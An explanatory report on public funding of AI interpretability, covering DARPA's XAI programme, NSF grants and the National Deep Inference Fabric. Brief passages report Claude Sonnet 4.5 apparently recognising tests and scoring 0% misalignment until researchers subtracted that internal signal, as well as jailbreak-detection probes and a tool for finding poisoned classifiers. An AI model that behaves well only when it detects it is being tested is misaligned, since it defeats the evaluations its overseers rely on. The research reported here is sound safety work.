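# Public funding for AI interpretability research: grants, industry partnerships and local expertise

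## What interpretability research is and why governments pay for it

Interpretability is research that explains why an AI model produces the outputs it does, from its inner workings or from its behaviour. Companies make large language models by training them on vast amounts of text rather than by writing rules for them to follow. The training sets billions of numbers that together determine what a model will output. Engineers can read every one of those numbers and still be unable to tell why the model gave a particular answer. Public agencies in the United States, Britain, continental Europe and Asia pay researchers to work on this problem, many of them in universities and some in partnership with the companies.

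For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that the US company Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may be reproducing this sentence from its training text, or it may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Both processes produce the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

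Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied what happens inside the model. Single neurons, the model's basic computing units, were of little help because most of them take part in many unrelated tasks. The team therefore trained a more readable "replacement model" to imitate the original. It was built from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to one recognisable concept. On the Dallas sentence, features for Texas linked the features for Dallas to those that push the model towards "Austin". This was only a hypothesis about the original model, since the replacement is an imperfect copy. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California, which they had collected from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento".

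Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed the Dallas features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "say a capital", it produced words that were not capitals. The model was using the intermediate step, although a memorised shortcut ran alongside it. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published, including this one, were the successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of only tens of words.

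### Explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability

The Texas experiment belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch that identifies the internal components and computations that cause a model's behaviour. Many funders use an older and broader label, explainable AI (XAI), for methods that make a model's decisions understandable to its users. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) mentions a radiologist who needs to know whether an AI-assisted diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features. She needs an explanation that helps her decide whether to trust the diagnosis, and a diagram of several hundred interacting features would be no use to her. The natural test of such an explanation is whether it improves her decisions. Researchers test a mechanistic explanation differently, by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

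Philosophers have tried to draw this distinction more precisely. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticize much XAI work for a divide-and-conquer strategy that doesn't show how a trained system works as a whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to be about the model itself, to give causes, to be open to refutation, and to be "ontic", meaning roughly that it refers to things really present in the model. A heat map that reassures a doctor can fail these requirements, while a circuit diagram that meets them may be of no use to doctors.

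Policy papers use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" more loosely. *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington science-policy organisation, welcomes the US government's new attention to "interpretability" and, a few lines later, describes the organisation's own proposals as advancing "explainability". *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, calls for "explainability research" to be a federal priority.

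The choice of label affects any estimate of public spending. Searching a funder's database for "mechanistic interpretability" will miss nearly everything funded as explainable AI. Searching for "explainable AI" will bring in projects on credit scoring and medical images that don't involve looking inside a model, and will still miss the researcher who traces circuits on a grant for "robust" or "trustworthy" AI. No official total for public spending on interpretability appears to exist for the United States or any other country. The first thing to check about any figure is which label its compiler searched for.

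### Grants, contracts and consortia

The form of public funding largely determines who chooses the research question. For a research grant, the principal investigator, who leads the project and is responsible for it, proposes the work, and the funder chooses among proposals. Grants have few fixed deliverables. The university can use the money to pay doctoral students and can drop a method that fails. The funder gets published results and trained people, but has little basis for complaint if the project doesn't produce a tool.

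Under a research contract, the funder sets goals and milestones and pays for work towards them. This works only if someone can write sensible milestones. An agency that wants a detector for deceptive behaviour in a model can specify one, test what the teams deliver, and stop paying those that fall behind. The university gives up much of its freedom but gets a defined problem and often a customer for the result.

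*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by a Federation of American Scientists policy fellow, proposes a long list of funding instruments besides grants, including prizes, tax credits, advance market commitments (promises to buy a product that does not exist yet) and "buyer-of-first-resort" schemes, in which the government is the first customer. Prizes and purchase promises pay only for results, so they need an agreed measure of a good result even more than contracts do. Agreeing on one is difficult in interpretability, and the memo calls work on standardised metrics "potentially premature". For now, this favours grants, or contracts whose milestones are based on a practical task rather than on "understanding".

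A co-funded consortium brings universities, companies and sometimes public bodies into one project. The partners contribute cash or in-kind support, such as staff time, data or computing. Competing firms will usually share only pre-competitive research, which is at an early enough stage that they can let rivals see it. The funder gets more research than its own money would buy, and partners who may use the findings. The university gets data and practical problems it could not get alone, but has to agree on a topic with partners who have products to sell. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes such a consortium of government and AI companies for the United States.

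Contributions in kind are hard to value. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for its models to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives academics computing and other research tools. The Center for AI Policy treats gifts like this as evidence that modest federal spending draws in a much larger industry effort. That may be right, but compute credits are prepaid use of a company's own computers or models, and $1 million of them at list price may cost the company much less. Credits for a closed model also give researchers only its outputs, which are not much help for studying what happens inside it.

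### The case for public money

Companies worldwide spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Watney, of the think tank Institute for Progress, acknowledged in testimony to the US House science committee that it was fair to ask why the government should invest at all.

One argument for public funding is that companies neglect some research. The Center for a New American Security, which works on defence and technology policy, made this argument to the White House in *Securing America's AI Future* (2025). It estimated that US firms invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost twelve times the Chinese figure, but still called private capital insufficient. It recommended federal funding for work that lacks "commercial incentives for prioritization or publication", and listed interpretability among the subjects for high-risk, high-reward projects. The Federation of American Scientists also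 includes interpretability in the research that industry may neglect because the commercial return is not immediate.

The claim about priorities is weaker than the one about publication, because interpretability has commercial value, at least according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that his company would try to use it to build a unique advantage, especially in industries that pay more for decisions that come with an explanation. But a company with such an advantage has a reason to keep its methods secret. It also earns little by carefully showing in public that a popular method fails, although Google DeepMind did so in 2025. Joe O'Brien of IAPS therefore asked that new federal programmes take on reliability and security research that industry neglects, such as how several AI agents behave when they interact.

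Another reason for public funding is independence from the developers. CNAS credits federal research with "institutional neutrality", but in a passage about evaluations and standards. To cover interpretability, the argument also needs the premise that someone outside the company must be able to check the company's account of its own model. Procurement shows why such checks are needed. The Federation of American Scientists wants agencies to prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses, but concedes that this requires a ranking of systems that is hard to define today. If the government has no experts of its own, it will have to accept the sellers' ranking.

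Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, frames the same worry as a security issue. Its *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes unpredictable AI in defence and intelligence work as an unacceptable risk. David Robusto (2025), of the same group, complained in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has much of the government's AI expertise, was chronically underfunded. His argument supports spending on civil servants as much as spending on universities, and the two are easy to confuse.

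The third reason is to train researchers. The field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, and Amodei thinks academia and independent research need many more. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Our Priorities* asks for both generous funding of NAIRR and more technical talent inside government. Researchers in this field move between companies, nonprofits and universities, or at least collaborate across them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, small nonprofits, MIT, Harvard and Northeastern University. A doctoral student trained with public money may therefore end up working for a company, which some taxpayers will see as a loss. Unlike the other reasons, though, this one does not depend on any particular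 method succeeding, because a student who has learned to test a method that failed can test the next one. Small countries have a further reason to fund training, because they need people at home who can use research published abroad.

The US government accepted at least part of this case in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which promised an interpretability programme at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The Federation of American Scientists warned that the plan would remain "aspirational" without money, staff and timelines.

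### What outsiders can do when companies hold the models

A small number of companies own the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and most of these companies don't give outsiders access to the models' internals. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights (its trained numbers) and internal activity. Outsiders can get that access only with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Concerns about the most powerful systems motivate much of the research, but academics often can't examine the internals of those systems.

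Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that research on "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, focused on DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model. OpenAI had built such models first but did not let researchers examine their internals. Bau and colleagues want a technical standard that would let outsiders run experiments inside a closed model without copying it, and sustained public funding for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a facility that works this way. Bau directs that facility and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, an interpretability company, so they are asking partly on their own behalf. That is a reason to discount their request for money, but it hardly weakens their point about DeepSeek, which follows from which models the companies had released.

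Cost is a separate barrier. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, noted that the expense of training a full set of sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, limited their use outside industry. They then trained such a set for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models and released it for free. An opponent of public funding can fairly cite this as a case of a company producing a public good at its own expense. But the company chose which models to cover, and within a year the team had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

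Amodei writes that interpretability has "the flavor of basic science" and that academics can study many parts of it without huge computing resources, but he asks governments for rules that make companies disclose their safety practices and for export controls on chips, rather than for research grants. If he is right about the science, publicly funded university groups can do useful work on open-weight models or check which published methods hold up. It would be foolish to spend the same money repeating Anthropic's work on Claude more slowly. It remains unclear how far results from small open models apply to frontier models, and Orgad and colleagues warn that findings from simplified settings may not transfer.

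### The dispute over whether the research is useful

A more basic objection is that the work may never yield tools anyone can use. The main example became the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's hard-to-interpret internal activity as a short list of active features, each ideally a single concept. The replacement model in the Texas experiment used a closely related network. By early 2025 much of the field was working on these tools, but researchers could not check whether the features were correct because nobody had a true list to compare them with.

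In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, reported testing sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with "jailbreaks", wording meant to get past a model's safeguards. They compared detectors built on autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and checks whether it passes a threshold. The crucial test used data sets and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The probe was nearly perfect, even on these unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even its training examples. One that used about twenty features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

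Smith and colleagues gave a lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They also said that the tools were not useless and had helped them find flaws in their own data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results, with simpler methods matching the autoencoders even on tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising. The two studies share two authors, so this is not quite independent confirmation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew in advance, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of those features.

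These results count against sparse autoencoders. They count less clearly against interpretability as a whole, because the linear probe that outperformed the autoencoders also reads the model's internal activity, and it takes less compute.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher and long-time sceptic, and his co-author Hiscott made a much broader case against mechanistic interpretability in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking individual molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, far more than the paragraph or so of explanation that a person can hold in mind. They argue that if such a short explanation were accurate, the model could have been far smaller. The explanation will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

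Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results. One study found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. Another found a clear pattern in what activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared with a different data set. A DeepMind team spent months locating the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would put fewer resources into mechanistic work and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

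The list is damaging, though it mixes different kinds of methods. Saliency maps are a classic XAI method and reveal little about a model's mechanism. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns of activity spread across many neurons, but this is also interpretability in the broad sense. The argument from compression is better. It counts against any hope of a complete account of a model, but less against a partial account that answers one question, such as whether the model computes "Texas" on the way to "Austin".

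By the end of 2025 the DeepMind team had also given up on the complete account. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that it would now judge its work by "proxy tasks", objective tests with some link to a real safety goal. Its leading example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a misalignment rate of 0% on existing tests, apparently because the model had become good at detecting that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers found the pattern of internal activity that went with this detection and subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This was useful because the ordinary tests had stopped working, and changing the model's internal activity partly repaired them. The method was also very simple, and Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, stressed in *Our Pivot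 To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it had worked better than more complex ones.

Hendrycks replied beneath the post that the outcome had been foreseeable. Another commenter objected from the opposite side, arguing that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to name a practical benefit within ten years. A funder has to take some position on this when choosing how to fund research, because proxy tasks work well as contract milestones, while the commenter's view of science supports open-ended grants.

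In the fullest reply of 2026, Orgad and colleagues concede that interpretability papers are cited mostly for their ideas, and seldom because they changed how anyone trains or evaluates a model. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on "actionable" interpretability, 21.8% had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues also cite some successes. A robotics team traced which training demonstrations were harming its system and reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Researchers extracted new chess concepts from a program and taught them to human players. Orgad and colleagues admit that such cases are a small fraction of the literature, and as interpretability researchers they have an interest in the field's survival. They would require authors to name the decision that a finding should inform, and to compare each method with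 plain prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), which often steer a model's behaviour better. They would still leave room for exploratory work with no application in view. A public funder could already require the comparison with prompting and fine-tuning in its calls for proposals, at almost no cost.

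## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

In August 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA invited universities and companies to develop AI systems that could explain their decisions. It planned to test the explanations on people and compare the results with those of an ordinary system that gave none. DARPA was building such baseline comparisons into its contracts ten years before Orgad and colleagues asked for them. The programme, called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), ran from May 2017 to 2021.

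DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes the programme's intended users. One is an intelligence analyst who gets recommendations from an algorithm that searches huge amounts of data, and who has to know why it picked an item before she spends time on it or puts it in a report. Another is an operator who tests a new autonomous system and must decide how to use it on future missions. Neither needs to examine the model's internal workings. Gunning, who managed the programme, and Aha, who led its evaluation, write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand and was interested in the psychology of explanation.

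### Explanation research before 2016

Research on explainable AI predates DARPA's programme, and the programme's own call cites papers on the subject from 1975 onwards. One of them, by Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso in 2004, already has "explainable artificial intelligence" in its title. Early AI programs applied logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, so a program could print out the steps it had taken. Researchers spent decades trying to turn these traces into proper explanations, with modest results. As Gunning and Aha point out, a list of steps often wasn't the explanation that a user needed.

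The problem came back when machine learning replaced hand-written rules. DARPA suggested three strategies, and again other researchers had already published work on each. "Deep explanation" means altering a neural network, or adding to it, so that its parts correspond to things people recognise. Zeiler and Fergus had visualised the layers of an image network in 2014. "Interpretable models" replace the network with a more readable structure, such as the lists of rules that Letham, Rudin and colleagues used to predict strokes in 2015. "Model induction" leaves the original model unchanged. The researcher changes the inputs, records how the outputs change, and fits a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had published a method of this kind earlier in 2016.

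DARPA's contribution was to combine machine learning, interface design and psychology in one programme and to judge the result by what users could do with it. This approach had a small precedent in a 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues, who designed and tested an explanation interface for a very simple text classifier. South Korea also funded a national centre in the same period. Gunning and Aha had reason to claim credit for the growth of explainability research, but wrote only that it had grown along with the use of opaque models.

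### Twelve teams and their budget

Eleven teams built explainable systems. Universities led seven: Berkeley, UCLA, Carnegie Mellon, Oregon State, Rutgers, Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Dallas. Companies or contract research institutes led the other four: Charles River Analytics, Raytheon BBN, PARC and SRI International. Most teams brought in partners. Foreign organisations could participate under the call, subject to security and export rules, and researchers from universities in Amsterdam, Edinburgh, Toronto, Guelph and Delhi took part.

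A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator, a role DARPA did not open to bids. Outsiders could apply in two technical areas, but the website for the programme's software toolkit, XAITK, lists three because it includes evaluation.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) lists $11.1 million for the programme in fiscal 2017. The next edition (2019) lists $17.4 million for 2018, a planned $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. These sums add up to about $73 million, which is an estimate rather than an official total because the 2019 and 2020 figures were not yet final and the programme continued into fiscal 2021.

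Divided among twelve teams, $73 million comes to about $6 million each over four years, before subtracting evaluation costs. Charles River Analytics valued its contract at close to $8 million, for a team that included Brown University and the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. Junior partners got much less. Michigan Technological University, part of the IHMC team, reported a four-year award of $808,450 in *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017). It reported $255,000 for what appears to be the same project in *DARPA Research Mentioned in AI Magazine Article* (2019), so its share is uncertain.

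### Contracts with milestones

DARPA's call ruled out grants, so successful bidders got a procurement contract or a similar agreement. For the first 18 months, each team worked on test problems it chose within two areas that matter to the military. These were data analytics, in which a system picks out items of interest in large collections of video, images and text, and autonomy, in which a system learns to control a simulated vehicle or other agent. For the remaining 30 months, DARPA planned common problems, which the government's evaluator would define with the teams.

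Each developer had to demonstrate a system at months 6 and 12, undergo a first evaluation between months 14 and 16, and be evaluated every year after that. The first evaluations took place in autumn 2018, slightly behind schedule. The teams also had to send DARPA a technical report every month, host a site visit at least once a year, and deliver their software and its source code at the end.

DARPA could change course by accepting only part of a proposal, paying in instalments, or treating the next phase as an option, which let a manager end weak work by not renewing it. It is unclear how often Gunning used these powers. Gunning and Aha mention no team that lost its funding, and all eleven were still at work in their 2019 account. One goal seems to have shrunk. In its call, DARPA asked the psychology team for a computational model, meaning software that could predict how well an explanation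 would work, but the timetable in Gunning and Aha's article lists a "theoretical model" instead. DARPA was still promising Congress the computational model in March 2019, so the difference may only be in wording.

DARPA expected to treat the contracted work as fundamental research, which teams can publish without seeking approval first. It encouraged open-source licences and wanted at least the right to use the software for government purposes.

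This way of running research depends on the expertise of the people who read the monthly reports. Gunning had more than thirty years of experience in AI and had earlier managed the DARPA project that produced Siri, and the Navy had its own AI researchers to evaluate the work. A funder without such people could copy the timetable and reporting requirements, but could not tell a promising project that was running late from a failing one.

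### A measure for explanations

In 2016, explanation research had no accepted measure of success, which the programme needed for its milestones. The call describes measurement as "a research challenge in its own right". DARPA therefore funded work on a measure and on the systems at the same time. While the developers built their first prototypes, the IHMC team reviewed what philosophers and psychologists knew about explanation and produced a model of how explanations work.

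In this model, an explanation changes the user's understanding of what the system does and where it fails. A more accurate understanding helps her do her task better and judge when to rely on the system. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. For example, a user may like an explanation that has left her with the wrong idea. The evaluation framework therefore tests each step separately. Users rate the explanation, predict what the system will do in a new situation, carry out the task, and try to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

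The experiments had four conditions. In the first, users saw an explanation with every decision. In the second, they used the same system without explanations, which isolated the effect of the explanations. In the third, they saw partial explanations, which helped to show which features mattered. The fourth was a control, a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. DARPA believed that the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain, and the control helped to show whether a team had made its model easier to explain by making it perform worse.

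None of these tests directly measures whether an explanation is true of the model. Users rated its accuracy but could not check it. The prediction test checks this indirectly, since someone who believes a false explanation should sooner or later predict the wrong thing. The lack of a direct test matters because DARPA's call had invited methods that would "rationalize" a model's behaviour by generating a plausible story about it.

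The variety of the early test problems also made the teams' results hard to compare. Charles River Analytics worked on detecting pedestrians in images and on the Atari game Amidar, the Dallas team on videos of people cooking, PARC on simulated drones, and Texas A&M on news and social media. Nobody could say whether a gain on cooking videos was worth more than a gain on drones. The common problems of the second phase were meant to fix this, but Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a slide presentation of the programme's results for the US National Academies, draws lessons across all the teams without ranking them.

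### What the user studies found

According to Turek, who by then led the programme, 12,700 people took part in its studies. About 10,800 of them did an experiment unsupervised, many presumably on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video.

People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only stated them. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make them do worse. Users' preference for explanations is therefore a poor guide to whether the explanations help them. On an easy task, a user may like the explanation and trust the system more because of it, but make the same decision she would have made without it.

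Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. This is useful for analysts who have to weed out false alarms, but it complicates testing. If a system is right 95 times in 100, a random sample will consist mostly of cases where the explanation adds little. Turek also noted that the measures could change over time, so one short session may not show how people will behave after a month of use.

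In a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, radiologists worked with a program that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in medical images. To explain each decision, the program selected images it had learned from, a few with the condition and a few without, that would best teach a person why it had reached its conclusion. The radiologists could then predict the program's answer better than they could predict the condition itself.

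This was a success as a test of explanation, because the doctors had learned how the program behaves. It is less reassuring for patients, because a doctor also has to know whether the program's answer is right, and the study found the doctors weaker at judging that. Turek does not say how many radiologists took part or give results for a group that saw no examples. Earlier Rutgers experiments, summarised by Gunning and Aha, are more encouraging. The examples made people's reasoning about the model more accurate when the images were unfamiliar, and helped them judge how far to trust its predictions when the images were familiar.

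Researchers at Berkeley let users advise a self-driving system through written rules, which it then took into account. Turek reports, without giving figures, that this made the car safer and raised users' trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved. More trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it, which is why DARPA's goal was "appropriate" trust. A higher trust rating alone can't show that the trust is appropriate.

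Everyone cited here who summarised these results helped run the programme, so the negative findings are more believable than the positive ones. SRI's early studies, for instance, found that its explanations "substantially improve user task performance", but the programme later concluded that this was true only when the task was difficult enough.

### What lasted

Guided Zoom, a technique from Berkeley, was among the most convincing results, though it had little to do with analysts or drone operators. It takes an image classifier's first guess, finds the parts of the image that led to it, and compares them with the evidence the classifier relied on in training. If they don't match, the guess can change. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird pictures, and by 1.4 percentage points each on dogs and aircraft. The gains are small, but they go against DARPA's assumption that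 more explainable systems would tend to be less accurate.

Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has tampered with so that they work normally until a trigger, such as a patch of a certain colour, makes them give the wrong answer. The tool generates altered images that approximate possible triggers, and a person tests them on the model. In September 2020 a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors of the time. The researchers also found that an approximate trigger was enough to set off the fault, so people other than the original attacker could exploit it. They collaborated on this work with TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research arm.

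Both tools are for people who build or check models, whereas the call was aimed at people who use them. By the time of Turek's presentation, the list of people who need explanations included developers and regulators as well as end users.

Several teams also studied the inside of their models. Charles River Analytics searched a network for concepts that a user had named, then added or removed each one to measure its effect on the output. The Texas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku follows the same logic. Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to things like wheels and handlebars, so that its system could justify the answer "bicycle". Carnegie Mellon improved a method for tracing a model's behaviour back to the training data that had influenced it most. XAI therefore funded mechanistic work under an older label, though these resemblances don't prove that later researchers got their ideas from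 the programme.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA promised that the programme's official product would be a library of software modules that defence and commercial developers could refine after the programme ended. The XAITK toolkit came out of that plan, but it is harder to establish how much anyone uses it. The Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), a notice published by its testing office in May of that year, repeats the programme's original aims and names no military system that had adopted the results.

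The effect on people is even harder to trace. The call required deliverables ranging from slides and monthly reports to source code, but not a record of how many students the programme trained. Those students may be the most lasting result for a university, and a funder who cares about training would have to require that record. Turek went on to a harder version of the evaluation problem, how to judge a decision when there is no right answer. He proposed comparing a system's choices with the range of choices that experienced human decision-makers make.

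### What did not carry over to large language models

DARPA had already chosen XAI's teams and its two problem areas when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in June 2017, a month after the programme began. Most of the systems the teams went on to explain either classified images or video, answered questions about them, or chose moves in a game or simulator. A user of such a system can point to one decision and ask for the reason. A language model that writes a page of text makes a separate choice for every word or part of a word, but users usually ask about the argument as a whole.

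The strategy of replacing the network with a more readable model has held up worst, because no list of rules can do what a large language model does. Attaching a meaning to each neuron, as Raytheon BBN did for images, also works badly in these models, which is why Lindsey and colleagues worked with features instead. Model induction has held up better in one respect, because it needs only inputs and outputs and so outsiders can apply it to a model whose internals are private. However, it only approximates the model's behaviour and may be wrong about the cause.

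The programme's user studies may be more relevant now than its software. A language model can easily produce a fluent reason for any answer, and the reason need not describe how the model reached it. People like explained decisions whether or not the explanations help them decide better, and this is a much bigger problem when every answer can come with an explanation.

DARPA could have moved the programme towards language models, since the call left the number and nature of the common problems open, but its plans for fiscal 2020 still named data analytics and autonomy. A professor with a grant was free to change subject in 2019, whereas an XAI team had to pass an evaluation every year. In return for this loss of flexibility, DARPA got experiments on thousands of people, which few machine-learning groups would have run without a contract requiring them. The agency chose one-year university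 projects for AI Forge, its 2026 programme.

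## The US National Science Foundation's grants and its shared facility for large models

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of computer science at US universities. Much of its support for interpretability goes to single professors as small grants. NSF judges each proposal on "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts", roughly its value to science and its benefit to society. The professor doesn't send monthly reports, as DARPA requires, and no government laboratory tests the result. NSF's ordinary grants run for three to five years, while projects in AI Forge, in which it also takes part, last one year.

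### Two grants from 2026

In July 2026 Zhengming Ding of Tulane University in New Orleans began a five-year project on interpretable AI, funded by one of NSF's *CAREER* awards for professors early in their careers. The award is worth $597,729, or about $119,500 a year. Ding plans to build models that learn recognisable patterns from data and combine those patterns into decisions, so that a doctor or an engineer can follow the reasoning. DARPA would have called this an "interpretable model". The money must also cover teaching materials, open-source software and student training.

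A smaller NSF grant, *Explainability and reproducibility in AI-powered science*, gives Chiara Sabatti's project at Stanford $270,000 from September 2026 to August 2029, or $90,000 a year. When scientists train a model on, say, genetic data and then ask which genes its predictions depend on, some of the thousands of candidates will look important by chance. Sabatti plans to address this problem with statistical tests that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all the findings a method reports.

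One of her tools is the "knockoff", an artificial copy of a variable that has the same statistical relationships to the other variables as the original but adds no information about the outcome. It serves as a control of a kind that few explanation methods have. A gene counts as a finding only if it matters clearly more to the prediction than its knockoff does.

Sabatti's award will help to train one graduate student. At Stanford, $90,000 a year pays for about one student, including the university's overheads and perhaps a little of the professor's time. At that rate, Tulane's $119,500 would pay for about one and a third students. DARPA's explainable AI teams each received about $1.5 million a year on average, more than twelve times the Tulane figure. An NSF grant of this size can pay for a young researcher to spend several years on one problem, but not for user studies with thousands of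 people.

Some of the Tulane money comes from EPSCoR, an NSF programme for states that win little federal research funding. Ding also has a second EPSCoR award, of $222,497, from a scheme that helps researchers in those states work with institutions elsewhere. The combination is sensible because a professor with few local colleagues in her field needs experienced collaborators as well as students. In Maine, EPSCoR co-funds an early-career award for computer-vision systems that explain their decisions. The University of Maine's *UMaine researcher aims to open the ‘black box’ of AI* describes the researcher's plans to write high-school lessons on the subject with a local education organisation.

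NSF projects described as "interpretable" vary widely. Another of NSF's *CAREER* awards, worth $563,385, funds interpretable models of complex physical systems, such as cell growth and cracking materials. The work closest to mechanistic interpretability is at George Mason University in Virginia, where a researcher named Yao won an early-career award in 2026 to study how language models write software. According to George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026), Yao's team will examine how a model applies the grammar of a programming language, recalls what it has learned and reasons about the task. The team will also study how training data shapes those mechanisms.

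Yao says many traditional interpretability methods don't work efficiently on today's language models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters. This is partly due to the methods themselves and partly due to a lack of hardware, which a grant of $120,000 a year is too small to buy.

### The hardware problem

A language model's weights have to fit into the memory of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 530-billion-parameter model, which needs about a terabyte. The largest model in Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 family has 405 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, it takes up 810 gigabytes, so a researcher would need eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs just to hold the weights. She would also have to split the model across the GPUs and fit her experiment into the code that coordinates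 them.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers to see which models researchers study. They ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models had become available in that time.

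Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think that cost and engineering difficulty explain part of this gap. That is plausible, but scientists may also choose a small model because it is easier to understand, or because they want to compare their results with earlier papers that used it. Cheaper access to large models would not change those choices, but it would help people like Yao, whose question is about the abilities of large models.

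### The National Deep Inference Fabric

In May 2024 NSF announced $9 million for Northeastern University in Boston to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which David Bau directs. "Inference" means running a trained model to get an output. The facility keeps large open-weight models running and lets researchers connect over the internet to read and change the models' internal computations. Northeastern University (2024) said at the time that no such infrastructure existed.

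The award is about fifteen times the size of Ding's and has a different legal form. On HigherGov, a website that republishes federal spending data, the page *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* lists it as a cooperative agreement running from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. Under a cooperative agreement, the agency is more closely involved than it would be with a grant, but it doesn't buy a specified product as it would under a contract. NSF often uses this form for shared facilities.

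The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois provides the computing power through its Delta machines, which NSF also funds, so the public cost of the service is higher than the $9 million. The Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 63 universities and colleges, is helping to organise courses and workshops around the country. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* describes the students who attend as future experts for their own institutions. An outside board, with members from NDIF's computing partners and from fields beyond computer science, advises on strategy and users' needs.

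### How a researcher runs an experiment

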